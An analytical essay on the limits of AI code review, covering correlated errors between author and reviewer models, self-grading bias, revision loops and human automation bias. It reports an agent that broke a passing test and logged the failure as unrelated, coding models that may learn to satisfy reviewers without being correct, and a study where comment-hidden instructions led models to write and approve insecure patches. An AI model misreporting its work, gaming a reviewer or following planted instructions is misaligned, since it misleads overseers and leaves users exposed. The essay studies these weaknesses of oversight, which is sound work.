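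Studies also disagree about whether AI-written code has a higher base rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests over the same period and found that 3.68% of the agents' and 2.34% of the humans' needed a verified fix. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the commits that caused the bugs and found such commits in a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. *SWE-chat* (2026) used the static analyser Semgrep and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, where the developer leaves the coding to an AI agent, and 0.12 in commits written by people alone. Semgrep misses many vulnerabilities and raises false alarms, so these rates are better for comparing the groups than for setting a base rate.

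A team usually knows more about a particular change than the project's average flaw rate. Large changes touching many files often introduce vulnerabilities as by-products of complex new features, according to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a repository, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. Multiplying 6.1 by Opus 5.5's ratio of 0.15 gives about 0.9. If both numbers applied to the same kind of flaw, the longer pull request with a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 would be about as likely to be flawed as the shorter one with no review.

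### Many clean changes, one flawed system

Customers use the whole system, so a low chance of a flaw in each change may not be low enough. If every cleared change has a 0.8% chance of containing a vulnerability, and the chances are independent, the probability that *n* such changes contain none is 0.992ⁿ, which falls below one half at 87 changes.

Suppose the invoicing company merges 1,000 changes a year, 50 of them with a vulnerability before review, and uses Opus 5.5 in the way described above. Even if its developers fix everything the reviewer correctly diagnoses, the company can expect to merge 13 vulnerabilities a year, all in pull requests that ended with a clean verdict. To have a 95% chance of merging none, it would need a clean verdict on every change with a ratio of about 0.001, more than 150 times lower than Opus 5.5's. Flaws may cluster, for instance when one developer repeats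 a misunderstanding in several changes. Clustering makes a year with no merged vulnerabilities more likely, but the average stays at 13.

Changes can also interact with code that nobody edited. One SecPRBench case comes from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code. A developer changed a function to expect table numbers from one numbering scheme, but unedited code still supplied numbers from another, so the function could act on the wrong table. In Firefox, a fix for a missing scrollbar on the settings page made the search box shift whenever a search had no results. Su and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to predict which other features need testing after a change. A reviewer could catch either flaw only by looking well beyond the edited lines.

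*Code-centric Learning-based Just-In-Time Vulnerability Detection* points out that a vulnerability may take several commits to form. Suppose the invoicing company adds a route that lets its support staff export any firm's invoices, and makes it reachable only from the office network. The route needs no ownership check, because support staff may read every invoice. A year later another developer opens the office-only routes to the internet so that staff can work from home, and relies on the normal sign-in to keep strangers out. Customers can sign in too, so any of them can now export another firm's invoices. The reviewer's clean verdict on the export route was correct at the time, and the later diff contains only a few lines of network settings that don't mention invoices.

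## When AI reviews AI-written code

Trębacz and colleagues note that the reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI is part of the same model as Codex, the company's coding agent. Many other companies have similar arrangements. In a survey by LeadDev, which runs a website and conferences for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026). The survey reached 377 people in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer.

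Most of these organisations still involve people in code review. In the same survey, 82% said developers review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. The second check doesn't apply to a clean verdict, because the tool has flagged nothing to verify. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, and the rest would struggle to tell how often an agent had approved its own mistake.

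A reviewer helps only where it is right and the author was wrong. Suppose a coding agent wrote the invoice route and assumed the sign-in check was enough protection. The same model may well make the same assumption when it reviews the route. Such errors are correlated, meaning that the author and the reviewer fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

### How separate reviewers come to miss the same flaws

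Reviewers can make correlated errors even if they have never been in contact. In an invented example, half of a project's flaws are in memory handling and half are in access rules, and three reviewers each miss 40% of flaws overall.

| | Memory flaws | Access flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Reviewer B misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Reviewer C misses | 70% | 10% | 40% |
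| A and B both miss | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| A and C both miss | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Each reviewer misses 40% of flaws, so if their misses were independent overall, any two would both miss 16% (40% × 40%). Reviewers A and B both miss 25%, even though within each kind of flaw, whether A misses one has no effect on whether B does. The figure is higher because the same kinds of flaw are hard for both.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule while studying N-version programming for NASA. In that method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee let θ stand for the share of programmers whose version would fail on a given input. For code review, θ is the probability that a reviewer misses a given flaw. If two reviewers come from the same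 population, then:

P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the table, that is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Even if the reviewers are chosen independently, their misses are independent only if every flaw is equally hard to find, because the variance is zero only then.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. With two kinds of reviewer, the rule becomes:

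P(both miss) = average of (θ₁ × θ₂) = average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same flaws are hard for both reviewers and negative when each is good at finding the flaws that are hard for the other. A and C have a covariance of −0.09, so together they miss only 7%, less than they would if their misses were independent. Hassler and colleagues' comparison of fuzzers and static analysers gives a mild real example of negative covariance. By their automatic count, 39 of the 112 bugs went unfound, compared with about 44 if the misses had been independent.

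Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied a closely related model to fault-finding methods and concluded that the value of combining them depends on how good each method is and on the dependence between them. A team that knows only the two miss rates therefore can't work out how many flaws will get past both reviewers.

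A clean verdict from B is worth less when A has already cleared the change. The flaws that A misses are mostly access flaws, and B misses 62.5% of the flaws that A misses (25 of every 40), compared with 40% of flaws in general. Anyone who multiplies the odds by B's usual likelihood ratio will therefore be too confident in the change.

The author also affects which kinds of flaws reach the reviewer. Suppose an AI author leaves a flaw in 1% of memory tasks and 7% of access tasks, and does equal numbers of each. Then seven out of eight of its flaws are access flaws. Reviewer A misses 62.5% of this author's flaws, while reviewer C misses 17.5%. If A is the same model as the author, a miss rate measured on other people's flaws will be lower than A's miss rate on its own.

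### Programs that fail together

There was little data on how much difficulty varies when Eckhardt and Lee wrote. Knight and Leveson supplied some in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs.

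Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such cases (calculated from the test statistic in the paper). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, as the specification required. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

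About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may catch one-off slips and leave the common misconceptions behind. The second explanation applies rather directly to coding agents, which usually compile their code, run the tests and fix whatever fails before opening a pull request. A large share of the flaws left for the reviewer may be misconceptions that the reviewing model also has.

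In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Twenty-seven of those never failed in a million inputs, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs were expected.

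Most of the failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' agents. When two programs from the same agent system each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time. For two programs from different systems, the figure was only somewhat lower, at 55%.

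Ron and colleagues are more positive about redundancy than a reader might expect from these numbers. When they let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the failures behind the 387 average, and two normal programs can easily outvote it. The triples that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the 419 on which programs in each language failed together. Voting mostly removed the individual mistakes and left the shared ones, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

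### Joint misses in SecPRBench

SecPRBench allows a similar test for AI reviewers, since eight models reviewed the same 265 vulnerable changes. The three that together found the most flaws, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3, missed 58, 63 and 67 respectively. If their errors were independent, the number of flaws missed by all three would be 265 × 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253, or about 3.5. Yang and colleagues report that the three found 238 between them, so all three missed the other 27. The expected numbers in the table come from multiplying the published miss rates in this way.

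| Reviewers | Flaws all would miss if errors were independent | Flaws all missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 3.5 | 27 |
| All eight models | 0.05 | 23 |
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 28 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in two harnesses (260 changes) | 13 | 37 |

Adding reviewers helped at first, but later additions found few new flaws. The best single model missed 58 flaws, and the three together missed 27. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of all the flaws but only 3 of those 27. The remaining four models together found one more.

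The pairs better show how much a second review adds. GPT-5.6 sol found 56% of all the flaws but only four of the 63 (6%) that GPT-6 sol missed, so using the older model to double-check the newer one's clean verdicts would add little. The second harness for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's Defending Code, found 31 of the 68 flaws (46%) that the same model had missed in the ordinary harness, though its search was much broader and more expensive.

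All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, but none of those 23 changes got a clean verdict from all eight. In nearly every case, at least four models reported something else. A team that required a clean verdict from all eight would therefore have held back all 23 changes. It would also have held back nearly every repaired change, because GLM 5.3 alone reported something on 97% of those.

Yang and colleagues list four possible explanations for the excess. The flaws may be inherently hard, the models may share training data, the benchmark's criteria for those flaws may be too difficult to satisfy, or the judge may have made the same error on several models' reports. Either of the last two would mean the models are less alike than they look. The researchers say their comparison can't distinguish between the four explanations.

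Thirteen of the 23 flaws are logic errors and nine are in V8. The models are generally weak on both, which fits the idea that the flaws are hard. Defending Code found six of the 22 that it completed, so a report could satisfy the criteria for at least those six. Whether the cause is hard flaws or shared training makes little difference to a team with a clean verdict, because another model is likely to miss the flaw either way.

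### How alike the models' mistakes are

Larger studies of shared mistakes use multiple-choice questions, which show whether two models chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On another leaderboard with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

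Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second, after allowing for other factors. On the first leaderboard, accuracy had a stronger effect than coming from the same company. The more accurate two models were, the more alike their remaining mistakes were, even across companies. The common advice to have one company's model review another's code is therefore sound but incomplete, because two strong models from different companies may have more errors in common than a strong model and a weak one.

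Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. A grader that makes a mistake marks it as correct when another model makes it too. The graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The invoice route could pass review in the same way if the author and the reviewer both treat signing in as sufficient.

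Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models' answers overlap than their accuracy alone would produce, and compared this with the grades one model gave the other. All nine grader models favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

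Those models are old now, but the pattern has persisted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Code review has an advantage here because a team doesn't have to take a vote. It can check every reviewer's findings against the code, so one correct report is enough to reveal a flaw. A reviewer can also run the code, and a test's result doesn't depend on what the model assumed. At the invoicing company, a test that signs in as one firm and requests another firm's invoice would fail on the flawed route no matter how many models approved the change. But somebody has to think of writing that test, and an agent that overlooked the rule when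 it wrote the route may also leave it out of the tests.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

Besides sharing the author's blind spots, an AI reviewer can grade its own work too kindly, and this depends heavily on how the team sets up the review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code patches and other actions, and varied where the patch appeared. In the baseline, the user presented the patch in a new conversation. In the other arrangements, the model either wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, or the patch appeared as the model's previous reply and the user then asked for a rating.

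The baseline ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than one that fails. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. The decline came mostly from higher ratings for incorrect patches.

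In a separate test, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in a project's code comments that led the models to write insecure patches, then asked whether the pull request should go ahead. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

Telling the model that it or another model had written the patch typically moved ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Having the model reason longer before rating the patch didn't reliably help either. Moving the patch to a new conversation largely avoided the problem. This fix requires only some extra computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation the model has already done.

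A team could easily miss this bias when testing its own reviewer. When the models rated patches by other authors, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in all the arrangements. A team that tested a self-reviewing agent on a stock collection of flawed patches would therefore see excellent results and then get worse ones in use. The experiments used models up to GPT-5 and short, simple conversations, so the size of the effect in current agents that work for hours is unclear.

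### What a model catches in its own code

The 0.99 in new conversations suggests that a model's approval of its own code is worth something. The model had written these patches itself, for problems chosen because a weaker model had failed on them, and it could still tell which ones would pass. This shows that a model can reject code it produced a moment ago, although rating a patch for a stated problem is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a pull request.

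OpenAI has had a similar experience. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

Checking code appears to be easier than writing it. To write a correct change, a model has to search widely and get every part right, while a reviewer only has to find one specific way the change fails. Many errors in generated code may also be slips that the model wouldn't make a second time. A fresh run of the same model has a good chance of catching a slip, but a much poorer chance of catching a misconception.

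OpenAI also measured how many known issues the reviewer found in its own codebase. The reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and the gap grew when it had less computation to spend. Weaknesses shared by the author and reviewer would explain this, though the two kinds of pull request may differ in other ways. Trębacz and colleagues nonetheless judge that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on the model's own code. Their test can't settle the matter, because the known issues came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer that people had confirmed. The test therefore leaves out any flaw that both generations of the model overlook.

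For the invoicing company, a clean verdict from the same model that wrote the code, given in a new conversation, is therefore some evidence that the code has no careless errors. It is much weaker evidence that the code follows a rule nobody mentioned in the request for the download button.

### Running the reviewer until it is silent

An AI author can respond to comments within minutes, so a team may let the author and reviewer alternate until the reviewer has nothing more to report. Part of the problem is chance. Suppose a reviewer is silent on 25% of changes with a certain kind of flaw, and the team runs it four times on one such change without anyone fixing the flaw. The outcome depends on whether the runs are independent or the reviewer is always silent on a quarter of these changes and never on the rest.

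| What the team requires | Flawed changes that pass, if runs are independent | If the miss is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must be clean | 25% | 25% |
| At least one clean run in four | 68% | 25% |
| Four clean runs out of four | 0.4% | 25% |

If a reviewer passes 25% of flawed changes per run, rerunning it up to four times and stopping at the first clean verdict lets through 68% of them (1 − 0.75⁴), assuming the runs are independent. If it passes 70% of sound changes per run, 99% of those get through. The likelihood ratio of a clean verdict, flawed to sound, rises from 0.36 (0.25/0.70) for a single run to 0.69 (0.68/0.99), so the verdict is much weaker evidence that a change is sound.

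Requiring four clean runs works very well if the runs are independent. If the reviewer misses the same flaws every time, the extra runs catch nothing more and may do harm. False alarms on sound changes might still vary from run to run, in which case only 24% of sound changes would pass all four. The team would then clear 25% of flawed changes and 24% of sound ones, so a clean verdict would carry almost no information about whether a change is sound.

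Real reviewers fall in between, and the evidence suggests that their misses are closer to fixed. Five independent reviews that each found half of the bugs would together find 97%, but merging five reviews on CRBugBench gained only about five percentage points. Repeated runs are therefore a poor way to gain confidence, and stopping at the first clean run probably does less damage than the 68% suggests, at least when the code stays the same.

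In an actual revision loop, the code changes every time. The loop ends when the reviewer stops commenting, whether the author has fixed the flaw or only rewritten the lines around it in a way that avoids comments. A clean verdict is even weaker evidence when training or instructions push the model writing the code to satisfy the reviewer, because the model may learn to write code that avoids comments without being correct.

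### Fixes that break working code

A revision can also damage code that was already correct. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment with three AI agents. One wrote a patch for a known programming task, another reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, acted on the comments. The agents did not share a conversation. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check whether a patch works.

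In one example, Claude Opus correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colour values. The reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model acting as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which broke a test that had passed before. Sonnet ran the tests, recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes, and finished.

To see how often this happens, Imbue had the reviewer check 15 patches that already passed every test. It raised issues on eight, requesting more tests for six and flagging possible logic or runtime errors in the other two. After the fixer responded, one of the patches no longer worked. Fifteen patches are too few to give a reliable rate, and the experiment had only one round of review. A loop that runs until the reviewer raises no more issues gives the fixer more chances to break a working patch.

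Review helped in other cases. A patch for Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, passed 22 of 23 tests at first. Anthropic's reviewer identified two issues, and all four versions of the fixer that Imbue tried then got it to pass all 23. In more than 70% of trials the score didn't change, though some fixes improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure. Across all tasks, the average score did not change significantly.

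The worst damage came from a detailed review. Another Ansible patch passed 16 of 17 tests, and the reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Sonnet changed four lines when it received a short summary of these comments, and the patch still passed 16 tests. When it received the full explanations, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the patch passed only eight tests. On average, Sonnet changed 46 lines with the full comments and 19 with summaries, while Opus changed about ten in either case.

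The original instructions told the fixer to fix the issues identified. When Imbue instead let the fixer skip any issue it wasn't confident about, Sonnet made smaller changes and the severe failures stopped. But the reviewer may well report a skipped issue again on its next run. A team that won't merge until the reviewer reports no issues therefore takes away the fixer's option to leave working code alone.

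## How people come to rely on an automated aid

After an AI reviewer clears a pull request, a person usually still has to approve it, and may read it more or less carefully depending on what the AI reported. The risk is automation bias, which psychologists studied in flight simulators in the 1990s and later in breast screening. In both breast screening and code review, a specialist looks for a rare problem that software has also looked for.

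Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A related term, complacency, means monitoring an automated system too little, typically while busy with other tasks.

A false clean verdict leads to omission errors because it contains no alert to act on. The colleague who merged the invoice route made an omission error. If the AI reviewer had wrongly called the sign-in check redundant and the developer had deleted it, that would have been a commission error. The developer could have caught that mistake by looking at the line. A clean verdict doesn't point to any line, so checking it means reviewing the whole change again. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*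 (2026), a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

### When it makes sense to check less

Some reliance on an aid is sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reading takes the colleague 20 minutes and catches 60% of vulnerabilities, and that each one she misses takes up 40 hours of the company's time. If 5% of changes contain a vulnerability, a careful reading saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 hours, or 72 minutes, so it is well worth the 20 minutes.

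In the earlier calculation, a clean verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the chance of a vulnerability from 5% to 0.8%. A careful reading would then save less than 12 minutes on average, and she could reasonably skim. A clean verdict from MiniMax M3 left the chance at 4.2%, so a careful reading would still save an hour. If a leak would take 100 hours to deal with, she should read carefully whichever model cleared the change.

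Over-reliance means checking less than the aid's reliability and the stakes justify. It is hard to measure because even people who sensibly check less will miss more of the flaws that the aid misses. An experiment that counted only those flaws would make sensible reliance look like a bias. We also need to know how much the aid helped people elsewhere, and whether they could have gained as much without missing more flaws.

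### Missed events in a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Each session included 100 events that called for pressing a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

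The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid.

Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. In the abstract of their paper on the experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote that participants without the aid outperformed the others. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but not of the overall score.

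Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses because of its correct announcements, but about two fewer on the events it didn't announce and four fewer because of its wrong instructions. Using the aid therefore made sense, but a student who used its alerts and still watched the instruments as closely as the other group would have scored about 95.

The students with the aid did no better at the joystick tracking task than the other group, and they reported putting in just as much effort, so concentrating on the joystick probably doesn't explain why they watched the gauges less. They also underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it too much, so asking developers whether they trust their AI reviewer may not reveal how much they rely on it.

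### Cancers the software left unmarked

Breast-screening software marks the parts of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might show cancer. A specialist then decides whether to call the woman back for tests. A mammogram with no marks is similar to a clean verdict from a code reviewer. In a British trial of one such program, the marks had no significant effect on how many cancers specialists detected or how many healthy women they called back. But the program missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how people respond when it fails.

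Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty had cancer, and the detection program had missed 20 of those. Twenty readers (radiologists and other staff who interpret mammograms) judged the cases with the program's marks available. They detected so few cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the program.

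| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was on the unmarked cancers. Experienced readers later judged six of the 30 cancers to be practically invisible on the films. Even with those six excluded, readers using the program caught 33% of the unmarked cancers, while readers without it caught 54%.

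The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers without the program also did nine points better on the correctly marked cancers. That difference could be chance, but it may mean that the second group was slightly more skilled. If so, the program accounts for only part of the gap on unmarked cancers.

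The readers also had a good reason to trust unmarked films. They had all taken part in the original trial, where each set of 60 cases had between 7 and 13 unmarked films and only one or two of those showed cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked films showed cancer. Only ten readers filled in the questionnaire afterwards, but five of them thought the program had been more useful than before because it had made fewer distracting marks. The aid they were relying on had become much worse without their noticing. Something similar could happen to a team whose AI reviewer switches to a lower effort setting.

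A more recent experiment avoided the problem of unequal groups by testing the same people with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten mammogram readers from Britain's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked alone, and 39% when they used the AI.

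### Looking less or judging differently

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when the program fails to mark a cancer, a reader may search less carefully and never see it, or may notice something odd but decide it is harmless because it has no mark.

Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their eyes on a point 0.44 times a second on average, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone, and held them there for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Those changes are small next to a 32-point fall in detection, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. But these averages could hide a large drop in attention to the cancer itself.

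The same could happen to the colleague reviewing the invoice route. She might wonder where the code checks who owns the invoice, remember that two tools reported nothing about it, and assume the check is somewhere else. Reading the code before looking at the AI's report might help, though the film readers were told to do the equivalent and still missed most of the unmarked cancers.

### The chance that a flaw gets past both

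Alberdi and colleagues treat the reader and the program as two parts of one system. Applied to code review, and assuming that someone fixes every flaw the machine reports, their approach gives:

P(flaw escapes) = P(machine misses it) × P(person misses it, given that the machine missed it)

The second factor differs from the person's ordinary miss rate for two reasons. Some problems are hard for both the person and the machine, and the machine's silence may also change how the person works. The mammogram data allow a rough separation of the two. Leaving out the invisible cancers, readers without the program missed 27% of all cancers, but 46% of those the program had left unmarked. That increase comes from the difficulty of the cases. Readers with the program missed 67% of the unmarked cancers, and the further increase is the apparent effect of the program's silence. (After the exclusions,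 only five unmarked cancers remain, so these percentages are imprecise.)

Suppose the colleague at the invoicing company misses 30% of all flaws when she reviews alone, and 40% of the flaws that the AI reviewer misses. Once she gets used to clean verdicts, the 40% rises to 70%. The table shows the share of flaws that both miss, for three possible AI reviewers.

| AI reviewer's miss rate | Escape if she misses 40% of what is left | Escape if she misses 70% of what is left |
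|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 40% | 16% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 35% |

Her reduced checking lets through 75% more flaws in every row. With the best AI reviewer, 17.5% of flaws escape, which is still better for the company than the 30% that escape when she works alone. With the worst, 35% escape, so the company would be better off without the AI.

Upgrading an AI reviewer may help less than a company expects, because the person who reviews the code after it may check less. Suppose the old AI reviewer misses 40% of flaws and the new one misses 25%, but the person goes from missing 40% of the flaws the AI missed to missing 70%. The share of flaws that escape both reviewers then rises from 16% to 17.5%.

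The formula gives slightly too favorable a result, because people don't act on every correct report. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, readers failed to call back 19% of the women whose cancers the program had marked correctly.

### Experience and fluent advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying mammogram findings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

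When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. These figures don't show how well the readers would have done with no suggestion.

The readers' trust was also more reasonable than it looks. An aid that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting ten cases right in a row, so its ten correct answers at the start gave readers good reason to think it was more accurate than it turned out to be. But they could still check its answers against the images.

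Experience seems to protect people more from an aid's false alarms than from its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it 19 times both with and without the AI. Taib and colleagues' experienced readers became better at dismissing the AI's false alarms, but they missed many more of the cancers it had missed.

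Advice from language models can mislead trained people too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which ran the older model GPT-4o. Some physicians, chosen at random, got error-free suggestions, and the others got suggestions with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% of participants in both groups used the advice, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the participants were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

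Like Dratsch and colleagues' study, the trial compares good advice with bad but has no group without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, that did include a baseline. Correct AI support made correct decisions far more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

### Attention, trust and shared responsibility

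In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and argued that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with monitoring the automation. A developer with her own code to finish and six pull requests to review is in that position, and the obvious way to save time is to spend less of it on the pull requests with clean verdicts.

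Trust also grows with each output that seems correct. Suppose 2% of the changes that an AI reviewer clears are flawed. The chance that 30 cleared changes in a row are all sound is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a developer could easily go weeks without a bad one. Even when the reviewer clears a flawed change, she may not find out. The invoice flaw may go unnoticed for a year, and until then she counts its clean verdict as another success, whereas a false finding usually lowers her trust the same day.

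In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors. A correlation can't show which came first, but Skitka describes related research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

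Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. All of them used the automated aid, and she told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events as the students working alone. Requiring a second human approval on a pull request may therefore add less protection than it seems to, particularly if both people have seen the same clean verdict.

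### Searching for something rare

People might miss a larger share of the flaws in cleared code even if they ignored the AI's verdict, because flaws should be rarer there. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for a target miss it more often when it is rarely present. The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner when they haven't found anything (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*).

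People can miss many more targets when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game about finding illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some laboratory misses are hasty key presses, which people catch if they can correct their last answer. But Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that about half of the cancers missed in breast screening might be missed because cancer is rare there.

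A good AI reviewer makes flaws rarer in the code it clears, so people who read only that code may miss a larger share of the flaws that remain. Among the cases the AI holds back, problems become more common. Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if an AI removed half of all mammograms as clearly healthy, the cancer rate among the rest would double, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He wondered whether readers would then behave as though cancer were more common.

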